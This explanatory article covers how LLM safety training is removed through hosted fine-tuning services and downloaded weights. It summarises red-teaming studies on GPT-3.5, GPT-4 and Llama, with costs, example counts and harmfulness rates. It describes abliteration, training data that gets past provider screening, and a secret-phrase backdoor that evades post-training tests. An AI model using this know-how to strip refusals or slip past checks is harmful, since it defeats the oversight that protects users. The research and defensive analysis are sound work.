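# Safety training removed from AI models soon after release, through fine-tuning access and open weights

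## Safety training and the three ways to reach a model

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse requests for help with things like malware or fraud, and test those refusals before release, mostly by talking to the model. The refusals can disappear when outsiders train the model further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. They trained it on ten examples through OpenAI's paid service for adapting the model to a customer's data, which cost them less than $0.20. The share of harmful test requests that the model fulfilled rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

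### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and the very large set of numbers they use, called weights or parameters. The model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculations again. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the texts in the training data more probable.

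The first and longest round of training uses text gathered largely from the web and produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a dangerous question, it may produce an answer, another question, or the next post in an imaginary forum thread, because the training data contains all of these. A later, much smaller round of training turns the base model into a chat model, which holds a conversation and declines some requests.

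*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes how this second round works. People write good answers for the model to imitate. People then compare the model's outputs, and further training uses their preferences as a reward to make the kind of answer they liked more likely. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, the model it started from, but different weights.

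Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and the raters prefer the refusal to a helpful answer. This training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate safety component that an engineer could lock. Learning to decline a question about malware also generally does not erase what the model learned about malware from the web.

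Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. Suppose there are *m* examples, each with a prompt *x* and a desired answer *a*, and call the present weights θ. Fine-tuning then looks for the change Δθ that makes the following sum, taken over all *m* examples, as small as possible:

−Σ log p(*a* | *x*; θ + Δθ)

The sum is small when the changed model gives the desired answers a high probability. It has no term for the earlier safety training, and it counts harmful answers the same way as any others. The same procedure can therefore train a chatbot to write in a company's house style or to stop refusing requests, depending on the data.

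Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, partly because the training software has to keep running averages for each number it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. The weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices, and the add-on is the product of two thin matrices. At the sizes *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, the original matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. The thin matrices are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and together hold 65,536 numbers, or one 256th as many. Wider matrices or thinner add-ons increase the saving. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reported 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than full fine-tuning and a third of the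 graphics-card memory. In its tests on several smaller models and on GPT-3, quality was as good as or better than with full fine-tuning. The method was meant for ordinary customization, but it also made retraining affordable for people with other aims.

### Three access routes

What a user can do to safety training depends on the access route, meaning the way in which that user reaches the model.

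Through a chat interface, the user controls only the text that goes in. The weights are the same before and after the conversation.

A hosted fine-tuning service lets the customer supply training data as well. The provider runs the training on its own machines, keeps the weights, and gives the customer an address for querying the changed model. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the only training setting OpenAI let the customer choose was the number of passes over the data.

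The third route is downloading the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. People often call such models open source, although most developers keep back the training data and the training pipeline. A user with the weights can train the model further with any data and method they choose, or edit the weights directly. Abliteration is editing the weights so that the model stops refusing, without ordinary fine-tuning. It usually targets a refusal direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activations whose removal suppresses refusals. A modified copy is a published version of an open-weight model without its refusals.

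Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. They add that a single such actor could distribute a modified copy to many people.

Hosted models have a second layer of protection, called the outer safeguards. These include input and output filters, monitoring for misuse, and account bans, all of which are separate from the model's weights. The provider can also patch a hosted model or take it offline. The table shows how much of this protection remains in each route.

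| Access route | User can change | Safety training | Outer safeguards | Provider's power to patch or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The text | Intact | In force | Full |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The text and the training data | Removable through the training data | In force; can also screen the training data | Full, including over customers' versions |
| Downloaded weights | Everything | Removable by fine-tuning or editing | Present only if the user keeps them | None over existing copies |

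*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last column with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because copies already downloaded keep working. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users have to choose to switch to it.

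Providers can also stop offering fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers can create no new jobs after January 6, 2027. The page also gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nobody can set a shutdown date for Llama 2, which Qi and colleagues also retrained, because its weights are openly available.

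Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same research team, argues that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model, and that policymakers should therefore put less weight on the distinction. This is right about safety training, which a customer can remove in both cases. It is less convincing about the other two columns, because the provider of a hosted model can still filter the answers, close the account and eventually switch the model off.

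In one recent test, outer safeguards produced nearly all the refusals. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten models 1,290 requests about software vulnerabilities, ranging from explaining a flaw to building a working attack. The seven closed models produced 5,614 refusals, of which 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. The three open-weight models produced 15 refusals in total, ten of which came from a filter at the company hosting the model.

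The 99.5% figure doesn't rule out safety training in the closed models themselves, because the researchers stopped each run as soon as a filter was triggered and never saw what the model behind it would have done. The test also covered only cybersecurity. Still, the result shows that a refusal seen through a chat interface may be weak evidence about the model's weights.

### How researchers measure removal

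Experiments usually give the model the same list of harmful requests before and after the change. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The harmfulness rate is the share that it fulfils, as scored by a human or another model. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also evade a request, misunderstand it or produce nonsense.

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4, used as an automatic judge, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, also uses a five-point scale but counts any score of 3 or more as harmful. On its scale, a 3 means partial help with caveats and missing steps. Two papers can therefore report different harmfulness rates for the same answers.

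The choice of judge matters even more than the threshold. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automatic judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, small general-purpose chat models given a grading instruction, caught between 6% and 65%. Gao's figures imply that the human labellers found about 45% of the answers harmful. The share would have been 53% using the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% using the chat models. Some of the low scores may come from the wording of the grading instruction, which Gao did not tune.

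*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found, using 6,642 human labels, that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average when scoring answers to prompts designed to get around refusals. It did not test retrained models, so the error for them could be smaller or larger. A rise from 1.8% to 88.8% under one unchanged judge is too large for scoring error alone to explain, but a ten-point gap between two papers with different judges may not reflect a real difference.

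Most pre-release tests apply these measures to the model as the developer built it. In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer or an outside evaluator retrains the model for misuse and then measures its risks. Tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives fine-tuning or editing of the weights, is still low. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the techniques meant to provide it.

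### Fewer refusals and greater capability

A model that has stopped refusing will try to do what the user asks, but it may not be able to. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested this by asking coding models to put security flaws into working programs. Refusal rates were at or near zero, and success depended on the size of the model. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, reliably wrote database queries in the safe form but could not reliably turn them into the unsafe form on request. The paper concludes that removing refusals only unlocks abilities the model already has.

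Comparisons between original models and modified copies have produced mixed results. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared how well four such pairs found vulnerabilities in small test programs. The modified copy of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the original in 0.7%. Removing refusals may not fully explain this difference, because a gap also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, which give a model little reason to refuse. The modified copy of Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than the original, with a success rate of 2.0% compared with 5.3%.

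In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) compared modified and original versions of newer DeepSeek and GLM models in four tests. Three showed no clear difference. In the fourth, a modified GLM solved 36 of 120 tasks and the original solved 22. But when a commercial service ran its own versions of the two on the same tasks, with different test software, the original solved 69 and the modified model 56. One likely reason the modified models had no consistent advantage is that the originals rarely refused. Saebo and colleagues counted five refusals in 1,290 requests to the same DeepSeek release. When the original does refuse a request, removing refusals can allow the model to give the best answer it is capable of instead of none.

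Removing safety training can also have side effects. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that suppressing the refusal direction in models that reason step by step typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that modified copies made more optimistic decisions on a task where the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions. A difference between a modified copy and the original on some other test may therefore have nothing to do with safety training.

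### What "soon after release" means

The relevant period starts when an access route opens and ends when someone first demonstrates removing safety training through it. This period can be much shorter than the model's age. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already available through the chat interface when OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service, and customers could not change its weights before then. If a developer releases a model with open weights from the start, the two periods are the same.

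The date of a published demonstration is only the latest date on which a model's safety training could first have been removed, since someone may have done it earlier and kept quiet. Researchers also spend time testing, writing and warning the developer before they publish, so a result can appear several weeks after the model becomes available for retraining, even if the retraining itself took minutes.

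## Experiments through hosted fine-tuning services

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo to its customers on August 22, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). It aimed the service at businesses that wanted, for example, a chatbot that always answers in German or keeps to a brand's tone. Training cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for each pass over the data. OpenAI said at the launch that, to preserve the model's safety features, it would screen customers' training data with its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4.

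Qi and colleagues published their paper in October, about six weeks later. They used the same service as paying developers, with credits from an OpenAI research grant. As far as they know, none of their training jobs set off the screening. At the launch price, the 20 cents for the ten-example experiment would buy 25,000 tokens of training. Existing safety work dealt with what people typed into a fixed model, so it did not cover customers who could change the model first.

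### Three kinds of training data

The researchers ran most of their experiments on two models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, on their own machines. Both models answered the 330 test requests before and after training, and GPT-4 scored the answers. None of the test requests appeared in the openly harmful training data.

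That data consisted of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that fulfils it. The researchers drew them from Anthropic's published collection of people's attempts to provoke a model, and checked by hand that every one was harmful.

The researchers wrote a different set of ten conversations, with no harmful content, to induce obedience. In them, the model plays an assistant that puts obedience first and carries out innocent tasks. During the tests, the model also received a matching instruction to obey. That instruction alone can't explain the result, because the original models received it too and fulfilled none of the 330 requests.

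The ordinary data came from public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with useful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains similar material about images. The researchers used LLaVA-Instruct only with Llama, which they first connected to a component that processes images.

The table gives the harmfulness rates before and after training.

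| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 obedience-inducing examples (highest result) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
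| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures vary because each dataset had its own system prompt, a standing instruction the operator places ahead of the conversation. The researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so each row is a fair comparison.

Llama fulfilled 1 request before fine-tuning and 165 after training on ten harmful examples, which took only five updates to its weights. With fifty examples it fulfilled about 80% of requests, and with a hundred it did no better. The obedience data was less reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 7.3% of requests after a short training run on it, and reached 87.3% only after the longest run.

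In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, the team reports that the retrained models became more willing to help with bombs and malware, although the training examples did not cover those tasks. They conclude that fine-tuning broadly removed the guardrails and revealed behaviour that was already there. This fits with the small amount of data, since ten examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry or programming.

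It also explains an apparent conflict with ordinary advice on fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for its cloud customers, requires at least ten examples for a training job but warns that so few won't noticeably influence the model's responses. That may be good advice for teaching a model a new task, but Qi and colleagues' result suggests that it is wrong about refusals.

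The judge scored only whether an answer broke the usage policies. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how realistic or practical the harmful answers are would take experts in each subject, but they found that the retrained models still wrote fluently and kept their abilities on harmless tasks.

### Losing refusals by accident

The rows for Alpaca and Dolly show smaller increases than the others, but they may matter more to the average customer. After one pass over Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 105 requests, up from 18. The researchers had not tried to make the model harmful, and for Llama they followed the officially recommended training procedure.

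Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a study assistant for high school students. The company trusts the original model's safety training and collects good lessons for the fine-tuning. It would check whether the new model explains algebra well but might never ask it about drugs or weapons, so if the refusals have weakened, a student may discover it first.

Screening for harmful examples can't prevent fine-tuning on harmless data from weakening a model's refusals, because even a perfect filter would approve that data. People with bad intentions could exploit this by looking for the harmless data that weakens refusals the most.

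The researchers suggest two possible causes for the loss of safety, without deciding between them. The model may partly forget its safety training while it learns something else, or the new data may push it towards being helpful at the expense of being harmless. Careless training settings generally made the loss of safety worse. Longer training didn't necessarily do so, probably because a model that has memorized its training data also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

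With every ordinary dataset, both models' safety weakened most on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. The developers may have included less safety training on these subjects, or the web text used in the models' original training may have made them harder to suppress. Either way, a customer who spot-checks the fine-tuned model with a question about violence could be falsely reassured.

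Qi and colleagues also find it unclear whether anyone would be liable, under the law as it stood in 2023, for harm that results when a customer accidentally removes the refusals a developer built into a model. The customer's fine-tuning may break the causal link between the developer and the harm, at least where the original model would not have behaved harmfully.

How often accidental loss happens in practice is less clear. Alpaca and Dolly are broad collections of instructions, while a typical business trains on narrower data, and both models still refused most of the test requests after fine-tuning. The GPT-4 experiments show that results can depend heavily on the model and the data.

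### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, November 2023) tested whether GPT-4's safety training would hold up better under fine-tuning than its predecessor's. This was a reasonable expectation, since GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market at the time and its safety training was better. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the part of a chat model's training that rewards the answers people prefer.

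OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning as a regular product. The team from the University of Illinois and Stanford worked as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, an agreed attempt to break the system and report its weaknesses. Like customers of the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning service, the team could control only the training data and the number of passes through it.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests with answers, and tested it on 59 other requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 gave useful answers to four of them (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). Those four requests may not have broken the terms. One was for tax advice, and the other three were for texts promoting gambling, payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme.

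One of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them. The labelling counted answers that fulfilled the request but urged the user not to go ahead, which Qi and colleagues' scoring did not. The test requests came from the same two sources as the training requests, so the test measured how the model behaved on familiar kinds of material. On 16 harder requests written separately, the new model fulfilled 10 outright and the other six after some preparatory conversation. Such preparation did not work on the original model.

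Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the work would cost less than $245. Most of that would go to people writing the harmful requests. Training would cost about $63, which they guessed from the price difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI had not published a price.

The retrained GPT-4 kept nearly all of its ability, even though a weaker open-weight model had written the answers it was trained on. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.3%, compared with 82.0% for the original and 69.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On other standard tests, the two versions of GPT-4 differed by at most three percentage points. Someone who removed GPT-4's refusals this way could have used nearly all of its ability, whereas earlier experiments had unlocked only weaker models.

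Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) returned to the GPT-4 service in December in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. Most of the team worked at FAR AI, a safety research organization. They thank OpenAI for research credits but do not describe the terms of their access. By then OpenAI was screening the training data for GPT-4 more strictly, which changed the results. The table gives the harmfulness rate on 520 test requests. GPT-4 scored the responses in the same way as in Qi and colleagues' study.

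| Training data | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.8% | 63.7% |
| 10 harmful examples | Blocked | 89.6% |
| 100 harmful examples | Blocked | 91.9% |
| 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca | 1.3% | 87.1% |
| 100 harmless examples from a safety dataset | 71.2% | 78.5% |
| 11,000 harmless texts in two stages | 80.8% | 90.0% |

The rate for the original GPT-3.5 Turbo is 63.7%, far above the 1.8% that Qi and colleagues measured, because each test request included an added cue that encouraged the model to start complying. The cue alone was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply most of the time. The original GPT-4 kept refusing despite the cue, so the increases in the GPT-4 column are due to the training. Those rates still apply to requests with the cue, and someone who typed in the plain request would often have had less success.

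The model trained in two stages fulfilled 80.8% of the requests with the cue and 3.5% without it. In a quick test with plain questions, it would have seemed almost as safe as the original.

In the Alpaca row, fine-tuning on a thousand everyday instructions had almost no effect on GPT-4's safety training, though a pass over the same collection had clearly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's in October. The GPT-4 result is some evidence against the fear that customers will remove safety training by accident. The 100 examples that did weaken GPT-4 are harmless but less ordinary. They came from a dataset built for safety research, and some pair an offensive question with a decent answer, which a company's customer service records would not resemble. Pelrine and colleagues therefore show that harmless data can remove GPT-4's refusals, but not how often a well-meaning customer would happen to use such data.

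The researchers also claim in their abstract that fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards from GPT-4. This number comes from a narrower experiment, in which they trained GPT-4 to disparage one politician, Hillary Clinton, and then asked it 20 questions about her. With 15 hostile examples, the number of negative answers rose from one to six. With 30 examples, all 20 answers were negative. This shows that a little data can bias a model on one subject, but not that 15 examples make GPT-4 fulfil harmful requests in general, so the researchers' comparison with Zhan and colleagues' 340 examples is misleading.

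The politician experiment is relevant to accidents because the 15 examples made up only about 0.7% of the training data. Companies sometimes train on conversations with their users, and a small group of hostile or conspiracy-minded users could supply a similar share without anyone planning it.

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4 on data that included ten real email addresses of public figures, mostly AI researchers. GPT-4 normally declines to give out such addresses, but the fine-tuned model produced addresses for 20 other researchers, and the team could confirm that 10 were correct. Eight of the correct addresses were easy to guess from the person's name and employer, so at most two look like private information the model had memorized.

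### Screening the training data

Providers responded to these results mainly by screening what customers upload. In the October experiments, the fine-tuning service's own screening had flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. When they ran the same examples separately through OpenAI's Moderation API, it flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. Two other public classifiers did no better on the requests and flagged 17 and 27 of the answers.

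A stricter filter was technically possible, since GPT-4 gave every example the highest harmfulness rating when the researchers asked it to grade them. They suspect that OpenAI had made its filter cautious about rejecting data, which would make sense for a new product because a filter that rejects too much drives away honest customers.

OpenAI tightened its screening for GPT-4, apparently in steps. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, the company began to filter some harmful requests, but their training examples still passed when they finished the paper in November. A month later, Pelrine and colleagues tried the same dataset, and OpenAI's filter blocked it, along with two datasets that other researchers had used to make GPT-3.5 reveal email addresses. The stricter filter did not apply to GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the openly harmful data in the table above passed.

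Screening can thus stop the crudest version of the attack, in which someone uploads a list of harmful requests and answers, but it misses data that contains nothing objectionable. None of the tools Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten obedience-inducing conversations. Later researchers also got openly harmful training data past the providers' filters.

Screening also means that the provider has to inspect customer data that may be confidential. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the company tries to limit this exposure when it runs checks on OpenAI models in its cloud. The evaluation runs in a private workspace for each customer, and Microsoft does not store the training data in connection with it. If the system finds content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer learns which category of harm caused the failure.

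### Testing the fine-tuned model

A provider can also test the model after fine-tuning. This addresses accidental loss of refusals more directly than screening the training data, because it measures refusals and doesn't depend on recognizing bad data.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a safety test of fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many of a model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model, using the same approach as for its base models, and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, and they don't pay for a training run that fails.

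Neither company's description gives numerical thresholds, so the checks are hard to compare with the research. A model that fulfils 90% of harmful requests should fail any reasonable test. It is less clear whether a model that fulfils 16% or 24%, as in the experiments with ordinary data, would fail.

Microsoft lists four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. It has no separate category for malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning, where Qi and colleagues found the largest accidental losses. OpenAI's list is broader, and its category for illegal acts should cover at least some fraud and malware. OpenAI still tells customers to run their own evaluations before deploying a model.

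A determined customer is harder to stop, because the test only measures how the model answers the requests in it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that fulfilled 4.2% of their test requests normally and 63.3% when a secret phrase was added. The two-stage model in Pelrine and colleagues' study had a similar gap, with 3.5% on plain requests. Such a test is likely to protect the company with the study assistant, but much less likely to stop someone who has prepared for it.

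### Adding safety data

A provider that controls the training can add its own examples to the customer's. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding harmful requests paired with refusals. Adding 100 of these to the 100 openly harmful examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten to the obedience data lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%.

With Alpaca, the benefit was smaller and soon levelled off. The rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The model did not return to its original rate in any of the experiments.

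Mixing in safety data is still attractive for a hosted service, because it helps against both deliberate and accidental removal of safety training, and the customer can't leave it out. But a customer who pays for training on its own examples gets a model that has also been trained on the safety data, and the researchers did not measure how this affects quality. OpenAI and Microsoft do not mention the technique in their descriptions of their safety checks, so it is unclear whether either company uses it.

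### Hosted fine-tuning in 2026

The strongest restriction is to stop selling the service, as OpenAI is doing in stages. It closed fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and, on July 2, to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, so the closure cannot be attributed to the safety research.

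OpenAI also now offers only a few models for fine-tuning. In June 2026, its guide to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4 were due to shut down on October 23. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a separate service that trains a model on scores for its answers. The service supported only the reasoning model o4-mini, whose fine-tuned version was due to shut down on the same date.

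Microsoft, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that current customers could keep fine-tuning two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, also offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. In May 2026, GPT-5 fine-tuning was in private preview, open only to selected customers.

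Anthropic's models are almost entirely unavailable through hosted fine-tuning services. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made Claude 3 Haiku available for fine-tuning on its AI platform, Bedrock, in November 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, alongside Amazon's Nova models and several versions of Llama.

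The newest closed model in the group is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fine-tuning for it became generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google released several Gemini 4 models on the platform that month, and its notes on them list many features but not fine-tuning.

| Provider | Language models open to fine-tuning in 2026 | Access | Safety checks the provider describes |
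|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | Test of the fine-tuned model in 13 categories |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5, four open-weight models | Cloud customers; GPT-5 for selected customers only | Screening of training data and test of the fine-tuned model, described for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
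| AWS | Nova models, Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Claude 3 Haiku | Cloud customers | Not covered in its list of models |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cloud customers | Not covered in its release note |

The last column has blanks because the Amazon and Google announcements are about availability. Both companies may still have checks, but a customer can't learn from these announcements whether a model's refusals will remain after fine-tuning.

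Most of the closed models in the table are much less capable than the current ones. This limits what someone could gain by removing their refusals, although a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. The published rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 can't be assumed to apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because they come from models with different safety training and from services that in most cases had not yet adopted the checks that OpenAI and Microsoft now describe.

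The four open-weight models on Microsoft's list are Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. A customer who fails a check on the hosted service, or wants to avoid one, can download the same weights and train them on another machine.

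## Experiments on retraining downloaded models, and why few examples suffice

Someone who retrains a downloaded model on their own machine faces no screening and no final check, so the model's safety training is the only protection. In October and November 2023, three papers tested how well this training withstood retraining in Llama 2-Chat, Meta's family of open-weight chat models.

Meta put a lot of work into Llama 2's safety training. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, describes the usual imitation and reward steps, applied to hostile prompts. Meta also had the chat model answer prompts with an added reminder to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same kind of answer without the reminder. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the imitation step alone.

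### Four studies of Llama models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, needed the least data. They trained eight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful questions with answers, using no more than one hour on one graphics processor (GPU). They then asked the models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, topics the training data did not cover. The original models fulfilled between 0% and 25.5% of these requests, and the retrained models fulfilled between 98% and 99.5%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat reached 93% after training on only 50 examples.

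The other two papers share several researchers, most of them at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. Gade and colleagues also retrained the 13B model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) used low-rank adaptation to retrain the largest model in the family on a single GPU. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, July 2024) extended this work to Llama 3.

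| Study | Model | Data and computing | Cost | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100 examples, up to 1 GPU-hour | No dollar figure | 0% fulfilled | 99.5% fulfilled | Average of six tests: 55.8 to 55.1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 examples, one GPU | Under $200 | 95% refused | 0.6% refused | MMLU exam: 62% to 63% |
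| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | About 18,000 examples | Under $200 | 99.0% refused | 2.1% refused | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes on one GPU | Under $0.50 | 0–23% fulfilled, depending on subject | 86–97% fulfilled | Maths test: 76.0% to 67.6% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes on one GPU | Under $2.50 | 6–40% fulfilled, depending on subject | 91–100% fulfilled | Maths test: 91.6% to 87.0% |

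Human raters checked many of the Llama 2 results. In Yang and colleagues' study, two raters judged 94% of the retrained model's answers very or extremely harmful. Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to identify refusals without knowing which model had written the answers, and another rater placed the answers between moderately and very helpful. The Llama 3 figures are weaker evidence of answer quality, because Volkov's automatic scoring counted any attempt to comply, however poor.

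Volkov's ranges in the table leave out requests for copyrighted text, which counted as fulfilled only if the model reproduced the text correctly. Retraining did not help with these requests. The smaller model's success rate fell from 27% to 17%, and the larger model's hardly changed. This fits the distinction between willingness and ability, since a model can't recite a text it never memorized.

Removing the safety training takes minutes, counting only the training run. That excludes preparing the data, because Volkov reused the datasets from the two earlier Palisade papers. He also reports that newer methods, including one that edits the weights without training, cut the times to one minute for the small model and 30 minutes for the large one.

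Volkov describes a steep fall in the computing needed to remove safety training, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. This trend is less certain than the individual results. He estimated the 2022 figure by scaling up the computing used to train Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following model, rather than measuring an actual removal. And Yang and colleagues needed only one GPU-hour in 2023, because they used far fewer examples.

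Even the more expensive experiments cost very little compared with building the model. Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing for the 13B model's original training cost about $553,000, more than 2,700 times their own budget. Only one person has to pay for the retraining. Low-rank adaptation produces a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with the original model can add to their copy.

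All four papers conclude that the retrained models kept their general abilities, which is broadly right, though the maths scores suggest a small loss. Volkov's two retrained models scored 8 and 5 percentage points lower on a maths test, and most of the models in Yang and colleagues' study lost up to three points on the same kind of problem. Volkov used shortened versions of the standard tests, which makes his figures less precise.

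### Results on newer models

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, and these experiments are mainly of historical interest, but more recent work has found the same problem in other models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) retrained Google's Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen models from Alibaba on ten harmful examples each. Gemma then fulfilled more than 70% of the harmful requests in each of three test sets. The larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, lost its refusals as badly as the two smaller models.

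The amount of data needed to remove safety training has also fallen further. In a review of earlier work, *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that does this with a single prompt and no example answer, while preserving the model's usefulness.

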